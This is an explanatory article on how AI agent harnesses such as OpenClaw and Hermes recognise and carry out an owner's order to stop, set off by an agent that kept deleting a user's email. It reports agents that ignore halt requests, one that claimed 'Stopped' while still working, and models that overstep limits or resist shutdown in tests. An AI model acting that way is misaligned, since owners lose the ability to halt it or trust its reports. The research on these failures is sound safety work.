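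OpenClaw's documentation calls this kind of abort "out-of-band". It is independent of the model, so it should work even when the model's provider has an outage. But it still depends on the chat app, the home internet connection and the gateway, which has to be running and able to read the message.

### Six words and a slash command

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from late February 2026, contains both the old matcher for stop commands and its replacement. The old matcher ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces and checked whether the whole message was one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". It also accepted /stop.

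"Stop" and "STOP" therefore worked, but "Stop!" did not, because the exclamation mark made it a different piece of text. "Stop please" also failed, and the developers knew it would, since one of the program's automated tests checked that the matcher rejected that exact phrase.

Yue's three orders all fail this check:

- "Do not do that" becomes "do not do that", which contains none of the six words.
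- "Stop don't do anything" becomes "stop don't do anything". It starts with a listed word, but the matcher compares the whole message.
- "STOP OPENCLAW" becomes "stop openclaw". The capitals make no difference, and the second word spoils the match.

The harness would have treated her stop messages as conversation, just like her earlier question about what the agent was doing, and handled them all according to the queue mode.

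This is an inference from the code, because Yue's version of OpenClaw is not public and she could have been running an older or altered copy. The chat offers some support. When OpenClaw recognises /stop, its reply includes the number of sub-agents it stopped, and nobody who described her screenshots mentions such a reply. She also had to kill the processes by hand, which she would have had less reason to do if an abort had gone through.

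### Release 2026.2.24

About two days after Yue's post, OpenClaw published a test version with a longer list, and the full release followed. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) credit the change to Steinberger and another contributor. They don't mention Yue, but the developers had almost certainly seen her screenshots. The notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of a message the program should now accept, and the code change adds "stop don't do anything" word for word.

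The new matcher first tidies the text more thoroughly. It reduces repeated spaces to one, removes punctuation from the end of the message, and converts curly apostrophes to straight ones. Many phones insert curly apostrophes automatically, so without the conversion, "Stop don't do anything" could have failed even after the developers had added it to the list.

The tidied message still has to be identical to an entry on the list, a rule the release notes call "strict standalone matching". But the developers added phrases such as "stop agent", "stop run" and "please stop", along with equivalents in nine other languages. Before that, the software passed "arrête" or "стоп" to the model as an ordinary message.

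The early code change included a test that the matcher rejected "Do not do that", but by the time of the release the developers had made it an abort phrase, without giving a reason. The phrase is a less obvious choice than "stop openclaw" because it is also a normal answer to a question. If the agent asks "Shall I unsubscribe you from these newsletters as well?" and the owner writes "Do not do that", the gateway treats the answer as an abort command, and it may never reach the model.

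The table applies each version of the matcher to Yue's orders and to some other things an owner might type.

| Message | Before the change | Early code change | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not do that | Conversation | Conversation | Abort |
| Stop don't do anything | Conversation | Abort | Abort |
| STOP OPENCLAW | Conversation | Abort | Abort |
| Stop | Abort | Abort | Abort |
| Stop! | Conversation | Abort | Abort |
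| stop please | Conversation | Abort | Abort |
| Please do not do that | Conversation | Conversation | Conversation |
| Stop it | Conversation | Conversation | Conversation |
| STOP STOP STOP | Conversation | Conversation | Conversation |
| please stop deleting | Conversation | Conversation | Conversation |

The last four rows show how closely the fix follows one person's wording. Yue's orders would now work, but "Stop it", which is at least as natural, would not. A stop sign emoji after "stop" would also prevent a match, because the February code removes only punctuation. The list had grown little by September, when OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* listed 20 English phrases, without "stop it", "stop now" or "cancel".

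### Two kinds of mistake

Strict matching often misses real orders to stop, though it rarely aborts a run that the owner wanted to continue. A panicking owner is likely to write "stop deleting my emails" or "no no no stop", and neither is on the list of recognized phrases.

The obvious remedy is to look for the word "stop" anywhere in a message. But owners use the word in ordinary requests too:

- "Remind me to stop by the shop on the way home."
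- "Which bus stop is nearest to the clinic?"
- "Stop my gym membership at the end of the month."

With a loose matcher, each of these messages would cancel the agent's current task, and the request itself would not be carried out. If the software accepted only messages that begin with "stop", the first two would no longer cancel the task, but "Stop my gym membership" still would. No simple rule about the word's position can distinguish that message from "Stop deleting my emails", because the difference depends on what the agent is doing at the time.

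A language model could probably tell them apart, but the stop would then depend on a model again, with the delay and risk of error that the list avoids. Checking an exact list produces the same result every time, needs no outside service and takes almost no time. An owner can also learn the list, though these advantages only help in an emergency if the owner has learned it beforehand.

Missing a stop order usually does more harm than aborting a run by mistake, so a matcher should probably accept more phrases than OpenClaw's does, at least while a run is in progress. When a message is ambiguous, a harness could also pause and start no new tool calls until the owner answers "Do you want me to stop?" If the owner only meant the gym membership, the pause would delay the run by a few seconds. OpenClaw's help page doesn't describe an option like this.

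#### What happened to "wait"

"Wait" was one of the original six words and was still on the list in the February code change. By September, "wait" was gone from the help page and "halt" had appeared. The page gives no reason for the omission, and the code could still include "wait".

A likely reason is that people in a chat often send "wait" and then the rest of the thought, such as "the receipt might be in my work email". Aborting at "wait" would throw away the search so far. But an owner who sees the agent doing something alarming may also type "wait". If they learned in February that the word stops the agent and still rely on it, they may now be sending the model an ordinary message.

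#### Phrases the owner chooses

GoClaw, a similar agent program, lets owners write their own list of stop phrases. According to GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the default list contains only "STOP", in capitals or not, and owners can add words such as "HALT" or "EMERGENCY" in a settings file. Repeating the word also works, so "stop stop stop" triggers a panic stop in GoClaw, although that phrase is not on OpenClaw's list. GoClaw checks for these phrases before any other processing and confirms in the chat that it has stopped.

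A panic stop in GoClaw also cancels all of the user's active sessions, whereas the owner's command in OpenClaw affects the session it arrives in. GoClaw has a separate /stop command that ends only the current session, but the panic stop is easier to type. That seems right for someone in a hurry, who may not know which session is causing the trouble.

Owners who write their own list can include what they would actually shout, or a rare word that never occurs in an ordinary request. The rare word avoids false alarms but is harder to remember under pressure. Owners have to set up the list in advance, and most will probably keep the default. It is unclear how GoClaw would handle "Stop don't do anything" with the default list, because its documentation describes watching incoming messages for the phrases but doesn't specify whether a phrase has to be the whole message. If it does, Yue's wording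 would fail there too, and if not, "stop by the shop" would cancel all her sessions.

### When the right words still fail

An owner can type a listed phrase perfectly and still not stop the agent.

#### The sender lacks permission

In OpenClaw, the commands.allowFrom setting lists the people who may give commands. Once an owner has configured it, the gateway uses only this list to decide who may give commands, so a person can be allowed to chat with the agent but not to stop it. If someone without permission sends a message that consists only of a command, the gateway ignores it without replying. To the sender, this looks the same as if the agent had received the command and kept running. All Things How's *How to Stop the OpenClaw Gateway Safely* therefore advises owners whose /stop has no effect to check that the setting includes their own sender ID.

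This could affect an owner who writes from a second phone or a new account. It also affects other people in the home, who may be the first to notice the agent flooding a family group chat but have no authority to stop it.

Hermes can have a similar restriction. According to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, its owner can divide users into administrators, who may use every command, and regular users, who may use only /help, /whoami and any commands the owner lists for them. If the owner doesn't list /stop, only administrators can use it. If the owner has named no administrators, every permitted user can run every command.

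OpenClaw used to have the opposite problem. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security notice from 2 March, reported a moderate-severity flaw that let people without permission trigger the natural-language stop phrases and disrupt active sessions. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.26, so for a few days unauthorised senders could also use the longer list of phrases from Yue's week. Version 2026.3.1 added the missing permission check.

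An agent could let any member of a chat stop it but only its owner start it. Anyone can press the emergency button on an escalator, because a needless halt does less harm than a missing one, and the same reasoning applies here. But in a large public group, anyone could then stop the agent as a joke, and an attacker could interrupt something the owner needs. For a family chat the more open rule seems better, and the owner of an OpenClaw agent can get close to it by adding the family to the list of people who may give commands.

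#### The command has company

OpenClaw's abort phrases and /stop work only when nothing else is in the message. "/stop you're deleting the wrong ones" is a clear order, but the added reason prevents a match.

An owner can put /status, /help, /commands or /whoami in the middle of a sentence, and the gateway will carry out the command and pass the remaining words to the model. Someone who has often written "/status and then carry on" could reasonably expect "please /stop" to work too, but /stop is not one of these inline shortcuts.

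Adding a slash can also make a command fail. In OpenClaw's terminal interface, which the owner uses at a computer, /abort cancels the active run. In a chat app, "abort" works but "/abort" does not, and the February code change includes a test that requires the matcher to reject it. On Telegram, where group members can address a command to one bot by name, the matcher accepts /stop followed by the name of the owner's bot.

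OpenClaw has a general setting that lets an owner switch off typed commands, but the gateway still accepts them on apps that have no command menu of their own, including WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage.

#### The command reaches the wrong session

/stop acts on the chat session where the owner sends it. Direct messages share a session by default, so a /stop from Telegram can end a run that began on WhatsApp. It does not reach group chats or scheduled jobs. If the agent is posting nonsense in a group, sending /stop in the owner's private chat aborts any run in the private session, but the group posts continue.

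This failure is harder to spot than a misspelt command because the matcher has matched the phrase and the gateway has acted on it. A confirmation can therefore appear while the harmful run continues elsewhere. To stop that run, the owner needs to send the command in the group itself and have permission to give commands there.

People also commonly confuse the chat command with a similar terminal command, according to All Things How. Typing "openclaw gateway stop" in a terminal on the home machine shuts down the whole gateway, while sending /stop in the chat ends only the agent's current run and leaves the gateway ready for the next message.

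#### The run is starting or has hung

A command can also arrive when the harness is not ready to handle it. Hermes had two such faults until 26 March 2026. teknium1 (2026) described the repair in *fix(gateway): recover from hung agents*.

The first fault affected agents that were still starting up. While Hermes prepares an agent, it puts a placeholder in its list of running agents. If a /stop arrived while only the placeholder was there, Hermes replied that there was "nothing to stop yet" and continued the startup. An owner who noticed a mistake immediately after sending a request therefore couldn't stop the agent before it began work. Hermes now responds to a /stop during startup by removing the placeholder and unlocking the session.

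The second fault affected agents that had hung. The /stop command sets a marker in the program's memory, which the agent checks as it works, but a stuck agent never reaches the next check. Its session stayed locked, and the chat showed "writing..." indefinitely with no output. After the repair, Hermes also takes the agent off its list at once, discards the waiting messages and confirms the stop, so the owner can use the chat again. The stuck part of the program may still be there, however, because Hermes's programming language has no safe way to kill it from outside.

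Both faults occurred after Hermes had recognised the command, so a better list of phrases would not have fixed them. The same is true of PraisonAI, which queues /stop by default.

### Was it Yue's mistake?

Within a day of Yue's post, other users on X claimed that she had needed only to type "stop". Tom's Hardware reported that several of them told her the word was hard-coded into OpenClaw. It was indeed one of the six words in the code, and sending it on its own would have triggered an abort if her copy had the matcher described above. The advice to repeat it if several tasks were queued was probably unnecessary, because a single /stop already cleared the queue.

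The writer at PC Gamer thought he would have tried the bare word "stop" first, but acknowledged that nobody knows how they will react when panicking. Panic better explains her screenshots. The agent had been following instructions in ordinary English for weeks, so when it didn't stop, she added words, as people do when a listener seems not to have heard. The old matcher recognized only the bare word, so adding words couldn't help, and even "stop!" would have failed.

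A WhatsApp chat doesn't display the list either, so an owner would have had to find it in the documentation and remember it in an emergency, when remembering is hardest. Machines with emergency stops usually have a large red button so that people don't have to rely on memory.

Yue used "rookie mistake" to admit that she had trusted the agent with her real email too soon. That admission has no bearing on how she worded her orders, so it does not settle the matter.

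The developers' response is stronger evidence of a design error. Within about two days, they changed the matcher, saying they wanted to catch emergency messages "more reliably", and dropped a test that had required a polite request to fail. If they had considered Yue's wording the problem, they could have pointed users to the documentation instead. Her critics were describing a way around the error. Knowing the word would probably have helped her, but a program that people address in plain language should not have needed it.

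They also overstated the command's effect when they replied to her on X that "stop" aborts "whatever it's doing". An abort may leave a shell command running, such as a loop that deletes email.

The longer list makes a repeat of her exact case unlikely, but it does much less for the next owner, who will be frightened by something else and word the message differently. If that wording is not on the list, the harness passes the message to the model, and whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds.

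## If the model reads the request, does it stop?

Once a steered "please stop deleting" reaches the model, the run ends only if the model replies without making another tool call. An ordinary agent loop doesn't check whether the owner has just asked it to stop.

Few researchers have measured what models do after reading a stop request. In the experiment most like sending one by chat, two older OpenAI models never stopped. Some newer models did much better in a different kind of test, but apparently no one has published a test of whether the newest models obey a typed order to stop partway through a job.

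### A halt during a server check

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave each agent the harmless job of checking a server's disk usage, memory, load and busiest programs, then writing a summary. The agent's only tool ran read-only commands on the server, and the agent chose which commands to run.

After the first or second command, the harness delivered a halt notice. The notice began with a fixed marker that software can recognise, and it gave an operator's request as the reason. It told any AI agent to stop running commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

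In half of these trials, the harness added the notice to the end of a command's output, below the figures the agent had asked for. In the other half, it inserted the same text as a message in the conversation. A trial counted as a stop only if the agent ran no further commands. The experiment also recorded whether the agent's final message mentioned the halt.

| Where the notice appeared | Trials | Agent stopped | Agent mentioned the halt | Further commands (average) |
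|---|---|---|---|---|
| In tool output | 20 | 0 | 0 | About 2.5 |
| As a message | 20 | 0 | 20 | About 2.5 |

The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. They always completed the job in 20 further trials without a notice, and they still ran the rest of the check when they were given one. Agents that received the notice as a message typically finished their commands and wrote the summary before acknowledging the request to halt, sometimes with an apology.

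The message trials are the more relevant half for the owner of a personal agent, because steering also adds the owner's text to the conversation as a message, after a tool has finished and while work remains. Tool output, by contrast, can contain text from any web page, file or stranger's email, and developers train models not to take orders from it. The message trials also rule out the queue as a cause. All 20 agents mentioned the halt, so the text had reached the model, but they still made more tool calls.

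The match with a chat app is not exact. Munirathinam doesn't specify whether the harness labelled the message as coming from the user. In OpenClaw, a steered message can also come with a note that the harness has skipped the remaining tool calls, which might make the interruption harder for a model to ignore.

### Other models, and a stop the harness enforces

Munirathinam then repeated the server check with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and, for comparison, GPT-4o-mini. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials, and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Without a notice, Gemini completed the whole check in all ten trials, so it was not just finishing early. Not all models, then, disregard a halt. But this repeat placed the notice only in tool output, so only the two OpenAI models were tested in the message condition.

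The final experiment used a simulated task and six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On their own, the models stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28, and no other model stopped in more than five of its 20 trials. Altogether, the agents took 195 actions after the notice.

In another 120 trials, the harness enforced the halt, and every run stopped. The harness searched each tool result for the marker and ended the loop as soon as it found one. The model received no further requests, so it could not make another tool call.

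That result follows from how the harness was built, as Munirathinam points out, and is not evidence of how the models behave. It does show that the software worked with six models, including when a model asked for several tool calls at once. In 60 trials without a notice, the harness never ended a run by mistake.

OpenClaw's abort phrases work on the same principle, but the marker in the experiment was easier to match than a frightened owner's sentence because the string rarely occurs by accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. The gap between 28 and 120 is a good reason to do this, but the owner's order still has to reach the mechanism in a form it can detect.

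### How far the experiments apply to a home agent

The samples are small, so a model that stops in none of 20 trials could still have a true stopping rate as high as about 17%. The work also has a single author. An early rule for detecting mentions of the halt produced a false positive in a trial that had no halt, because the test account's name contained one of the keywords. Munirathinam noticed the error and replaced the rule.

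A bigger problem is that the job was harmless. Two or three more read-only commands on a server do no damage, and a model might reasonably finish them before handing over. Munirathinam acknowledges that an agent "wrapping up" differs from one ignoring the halt, and that the experiment cannot tell them apart. In an inbox, one more command could trash hundreds of emails. A model might be more careful there, but these trials cannot show whether it would be.

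The notice also read less like a person's message than a formatted announcement to any automated agent. An owner's "STOP" comes from the person who set the task and who may already have written twice, which could make a model more likely to obey it. But the notice was more explicit than most owners would be in a panic, because it stated that the agent should run no more commands.

A low score for halts in tool output, such as Claude Sonnet 5's at most five stops in 20, is weak evidence about whether a model would obey its own user. If an agent obeyed every instruction it found in tool output, anyone could halt it by sending its owner an email, so developers train models to resist planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of such attacks in one internal test, up from 96.23%. As this training improves, halts in tool output will probably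 work less often.

### When users change the request instead

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied the more common case in which a user wants the work to continue, but differently. They used 165 tasks on realistic test versions of websites, including a forum, a map and an online shop.

For each task, the researchers wrote an incomplete or faulty request and a later message that fixed it. An addition supplied a missing detail, a revision corrected a wrong one, and a retraction removed an unnecessary condition. They let the agent finish the original request, then replayed the run to 60% of its length, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They checked that each message was needed to get the right result.

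The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed correctly after the message, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

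Models can act on a message that arrives during a run. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 4 of the 165 revision tasks without a correction sent mid-run and 89 with one. Most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the message.

The remaining failures don't show how often models ignored a message. The tasks were difficult, so some of these failures would probably have occurred without any interruption, and Zou and colleagues give no results for agents that had the complete, correct request from the start.

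Agents typically failed by continuing to act on an assumption that the user's new message had made obsolete. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. It had already entered a starting point on the map page and clicked "Go" when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, another place in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the routes before answering.

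An agent that fails this way may still acknowledge the message, as the agents in the server check mentioned the halt after ignoring it. Agents also tended to use more text when they failed both with and without the message. Zou and colleagues interpret this as long but unproductive replanning.

The researchers also varied when the message arrived. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when it came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. The researchers conclude that weaker models have more trouble with late messages, but the evidence needs checking. The published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical to the last decimal at three of the four positions, which suggests a copying error.

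This study did not test orders to stop. A retraction such as "it doesn't have to be under $50" removes a condition but leaves the job in place. A stop is easier to obey in one way, because the agent has no form to correct and no new plan to make, but it requires the model to abandon the original request altogether.

### Tests of newer models

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests stopping more closely. It puts 12 models through 1,072 simulated scenarios covering 16 kinds of risk. In 67 of these, the agent is managing work such as warehouse transport or medication dispensing when it receives a clear order to stop, pause or wait for human review. Another AI model then plays someone who presses the agent to carry on, perhaps because the job is nearly finished or a deadline is close.

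Each model went through every scenario twice, once with an added safety warning, for up to four exchanges each time. An AI judge then read the record and rated the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The judge was supposed to rate an agent unsafe if the agent went ahead with the interrupted work, even after acknowledging the pause.

According to one of the judges, Llama 3.3 70B behaved unsafely in 91% of these interruption trials and Doubao-Seed-1.6 in 24.6%. The figure was 8.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.1 had no unsafe trials. The average for all 12 models was 12.3%, well below the study's average of 47.1% for all kinds of risk.

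GPT-4o-mini never stopped in the server check, yet it behaved safely in more than nine out of ten of these trials. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defined failure. Jia and colleagues allow an agent to keep reading data after a stop command as long as it changes nothing, so an agent that finished a read-only server check would probably have passed. Their standard is also closer to what an owner needs, since Yue would have had little reason to run to her computer if the agent had only been reading her mail.

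The set-up also differs from a chat app in that the tools were simulated and the order to stop was central to each scenario, rather than a short message interrupting a long run. The pressure to continue made the test harder, because an owner who says "stop" doesn't normally argue for the opposite in the next message.

The ratings are also uncertain. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the judge that produced these figures, rated 84.7% of trials unsafe in a neighbouring category about accepting corrections, while GPT-5.4, the study's main judge, placed that category among the less serious problems. However, both judges found relatively few failures to respect an interruption.

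These models are newer than GPT-4o, but none is among the latest. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, October 2026) compares eight tests of how agents handle events that occur while they work. The events include changed requirements, failed tools and delayed results, but not a user's order to stop. The paper's own test covers results that arrive from sub-agents while the main agent is busy. Nine agents, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100. Recent models can therefore still have trouble with information that arrives mid-task, though a late report from a sub-agent is much harder to interpret than "stop".

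The developers' own publications offer indirect evidence. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and less likely to take destructive actions. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. A model that stays within the limits of a task may also be more likely to stop when told to, but these results don't establish that.

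### Why would a model continue?

A model that continues after a stop request may have missed the request, treated it as a comment on the task, or prioritized finishing. These failures look the same to the owner but need different fixes.

In the server trials where the notice appeared in tool output, the agents most likely missed it. They were looking for disk and memory figures, and none of their final messages mentioned the halt. But a model could also have recognised the notice and dismissed it as a planted instruction without mentioning it. In either case, the remedy is to deliver the request as a message from the user, as OpenClaw's steering does. A missed notice cannot explain the trials in which every agent mentioned the halt.

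A model might instead read the request and misjudge its scope. "Please stop deleting" could mean that the agent should do nothing more or that it should archive the remaining emails. "Do not do that", Yue's first order, could refer to the whole clean-up or only to the latest command, and a model that assumed the latter might try another method. The halt notice in the server check could also be misunderstood, because it asked for a report and the original job ended with a summary. An agent could finish the check and appear to satisfy both. Clearer wording, such as "Stop all work on my email and run nothing else", may help, but none of these studies tested it.

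Munirathinam favours the remaining explanation, that the unfinished task outweighed the halt. Another part of the study supports this. When agents first connected to a server, they received a similar notice telling automated visitors to leave. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15 of 20, although both had ignored the halt once work was under way. The comparison is imperfect because the wording differed and a notice at the start has less text around it, but the models could evidently understand and follow such an instruction.

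Other evidence suggests that models can overstep limits to complete a task. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company also monitored Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Those attempts served the user's task rather than a separate aim. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests by other researchers.

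An agent can also fail to follow advice that would help it finish. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examined programming agents that received corrections while they worked. When an agent was corrected and then failed on a problem it could otherwise solve, the advice was nearly always right and the agent had not carried it out. The study recommends training models on examples that include such corrections, because training that rewards only the final result may not teach them to follow guidance while they work.

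Training can also make a model more likely to stop. According to the developer guidance in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model is more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to continue. This should reduce the number of runs that go wrong, because an agent that asks before a mass deletion gives its owner a chance to say no. But asking first is a different ability from halting on request in the middle of a job.

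Even a model's statement that it has stopped is weak evidence. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a programming agent replied "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and immediately began a new task. The fault may have been in Cursor's software rather than the model. But the reply was only text the model produced, and an owner reading it on a phone could not have known the agent was still working.

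## What keeps running after a stop is accepted?

An abort ends the run without relying on the model to stop, but work the agent has already started may continue outside the run. A shell command runs as a separate program on the home computer, a sub-agent has its own loop, and an email may already be on another company's server.

### What an abort does

Harnesses differ in the details and the order, but a complete abort has five steps:

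1. The harness cancels its request to the model and ignores any tool calls in a half-finished response. The provider may go on generating text for a moment, but nothing acts on it.
2. It starts no further tools. Joshi warns that a harness that checks for a stop only once in each round of tool calls can let one slip through, and recommends a check before every tool.
3. It ends the tool that is running, or just stops waiting for it. The chat may look the same in both cases, but in the second the tool continues.
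4. It clears the queue. Otherwise a waiting message, perhaps an earlier request to hurry up, can start a new run as soon as the old one ends.
5. It stops the sub-agents.

A /stop typed into an OpenClaw chat is meant to cover all five. Other programs that control OpenClaw can request narrower aborts. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, one such abort leaves sub-agents running, and another leaves queued messages in place unless the program also requests clearing them. A stop button in a third-party app could therefore stop less than a typed /stop.

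The third step matters most in the earlier example of a single shell command that trashes 600 emails in 90 seconds. If "stop" arrives after two seconds and the harness only stops waiting for the command, the chat can show that the run is over while the command keeps trashing email for another 88 seconds.

### "Aborted before completion"

Joshi found this fault in Crewroom, Joshi's own harness. The agent started a 30-second command, and four seconds later the harness received Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for interrupting a program in a terminal. The harness immediately recorded the result as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its changes. The harness waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with a success code. This happened in all three runs.

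The stop partly worked, because the harness sent no new request to the model. In one further run, Ctrl-C arrived while the model was still producing text, and everything ended immediately.

Joshi lists five conditions a stop should meet. "Tested" means the condition passed a test in Crewroom. "Open" here means the Ctrl-C trial showed that the condition was not met.

| Condition after a stop | Status |
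|---|---|
| No tool starts, and the harness creates no new request to the model | Tested |
| The harness withdraws every open approval request | Tested |
| Sub-agents stop and report who stopped them | Tested |
| The model later receives only true information about what happened | Open |
| The program runs its end-of-session steps and exits with the correct code | Open |

None of the five requires the running command to end. Joshi treats that as a design choice, although the suggested test checks for surviving processes. Crewroom failed because it gave a false report and returned the wrong exit code.

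A false report can cause further harm in the next run. If the command sent an email but the model reads that the harness aborted it, the model may send the email again. A code change to OpenAI's Codex, *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, uses more careful wording, telling the model that aborted commands "may have partially executed" and that it should check before retrying.

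The trial covers one harness, run from a terminal with a scripted substitute for the model, so it can't show how common the fault is. Related faults appeared in the same set of tests. Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and delayed the run for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited, though Joshi didn't measure how much longer they ran.

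### How the signal reaches a tool

*Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for programming agents that also powers a chat bot on Telegram and other apps. The main agent and its sub-agents share one abort controller, so a single signal reaches them all. The engine handles an interruption after the model has responded, just before each tool starts, while a tool is running, and before the next request to the model. It writes placeholder results for tool calls that haven't started, to satisfy the rule that every call needs a result.

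The account of the third point covers how the engine distinguishes an abort from a user's refusal, but not how it ends the tool. If a command exceeds its time limit, the engine moves it to the background instead of killing it. The agent can then check on it or send it a termination signal.

The harness in *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) passes a cancellation token, which a tool can check to learn whether it should quit, only to tools that support one. A tool without that support presumably runs to its end. The harness also records a final event for every call that started, but an entry marked "cancelled" is weak evidence that the work has ended if the tool could not receive the signal.

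Sema Code's shared controller is better suited to stopping a group of agents, while Agentao's tokens can cancel work inside a running tool if its programmer wrote the tool to respond to them. Neither paper measures how often cancellation succeeds.

### Commands and their children

A harness often runs a command by starting a shell, which then starts the program that does the work. In Zoo Code, a programming agent, killing only the shell leaves that program running because the shell exits without passing on the signal, as awschmeder (2026) explains in *kill entire process group on Stop so child commands are not orphaned*. The proposed fix sends the signal to the whole process group, a set of related processes that the operating system can signal together.

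In *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a Cursor user explains how to reproduce a similar fault. The user asked the agent to run "sleep 300", which does nothing for five minutes, then pressed Stop. The command kept running, but now under systemd, the program that manages services on many Linux computers. A loop that deletes email could survive in the same way.

A user of Google's Antigravity describes a worse case in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*. Stop Task and Cancel Task had no visible effect and produced no error. Leftover processes used nearly all the spare processor capacity until the user force-quit them. The same thing happened with three models, which suggests the fault was in the harness.

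Signalling the whole process group doesn't stop processes that have left it. OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool* describes a way to track these processes on Linux. On macOS, OpenClaw can't detect them, and they keep running even after the gateway stops. This gap is important because many people run OpenClaw on a Mac mini.

### Background processes

By default, OpenClaw moves an ordinary command to the background if it runs for more than ten seconds, and the agent continues with other work. A steered message would therefore wait 88 seconds for a loop to finish, as in the example, only if the model had set the command to wait for its result or the owner had disabled background commands. Otherwise the message could reach the model after about eight seconds, but the loop would keep running unless something killed it.

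OpenClaw's help page from September tells owners to stop background processes by asking the agent to run "process action:kill" with the process's ID. This suggests that /stop didn't reliably reach those processes at the time. The advice is reasonable for a web server that nobody needs any more, but it is circular when the agent is the problem, because the request starts a new run with the same model and conversation. That conversation includes the task the owner has just stopped, and the model might resume it instead of killing the process. If instructions hidden in a malicious email caused the trouble, they may still be in the conversation. The owner also may not know the ID, in which case the model has to pick out the right process.

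As of late November, according to OpenClaw, /stop also cancels the ordinary commands that belong to the stopped request, including those that moved to the background after ten seconds. It waits for them to shut down, reports when it can't confirm that they did, and cancels the follow-up run that would normally start when such a command finishes.

Some processes still need separate action:

| What is running | Does /stop end it? | What else can end it |
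|---|---|---|
| An ordinary command from the stopped request | Yes | A kill request for that process |
| A service the agent deliberately started in the background | No | A kill request, or resetting the session |
| A durable service, which survives gateway restarts | No | A kill request |
| A process left behind by a command that has finished | Not listed as a way to end it | A kill request, resetting the session or stopping the gateway |
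| A detached process that OpenClaw can't see on macOS | No | The Mac's own tools |

A service deliberately started in the background has no time limit by default, and one session can have up to 16 of them. For an owner with only a phone, resetting the session with /new or /reset may be the best way to stop them, because the harness carries out the reset without the model. However, according to OpenClaw's documentation in September, a reset left running processes alone, so whether this works depends on the version. An owner who can open the Control UI can also press Stop beside a process in the Processes panel.

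When an agent asks OpenClaw to kill a process, OpenClaw first reports that termination has been requested but not yet confirmed, so the agent has to check again. The agent can also "remove" a process, which hides it from the list before it has ended. If the agent then writes "I've killed it", the owner can't tell whether the agent waited for confirmation.

"Stop" also means different things in different programs. In Codex, interrupting a run leaves background terminals open by design. A separate clean-up command, renamed /stop in the change mentioned above, closes them.

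### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

An OpenClaw sub-agent keeps running after the agent that started it finishes or times out. It can also start its own sub-agents, down to five levels by default, so a stop command has to reach every agent in the tree. Yust's *Agents*, a code change dated 14 February 2026, added a kill command that does this, with a test for the case where an agent in the middle has finished but its sub-agents are still working.

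The same change removed the sub-agents' default ten-minute time limit, which had been cutting off long jobs. This was sensible, but it meant that a sub-agent that missed a stop would no longer end by itself after ten minutes.

In current versions of OpenClaw, the reply to /stop counts both the sub-agents that stopped and those that failed to stop. It treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. A reply such as "three stopped, one failed" is more useful than "stopped" because the owner can see that work remains.

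A /stop in the owner's usual chat does not stop scheduled jobs. Even when the owner ends one run of a job, its schedule remains, and the job can start again at the next set time. Conversely, if the agent starts a test command before setting up an hourly clean-up of old email, deleting the schedule prevents future clean-ups but leaves the test command running until someone stops it separately.

### Approvals that are still open

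Many harnesses require the owner's approval before a risky action. Suppose the agent asks for permission to send an email, and the owner replies "stop" instead of pressing Allow or Deny. The run ends, but the request may remain on the phone's screen. If the owner accidentally presses Allow an hour later, a badly designed harness sends the email.

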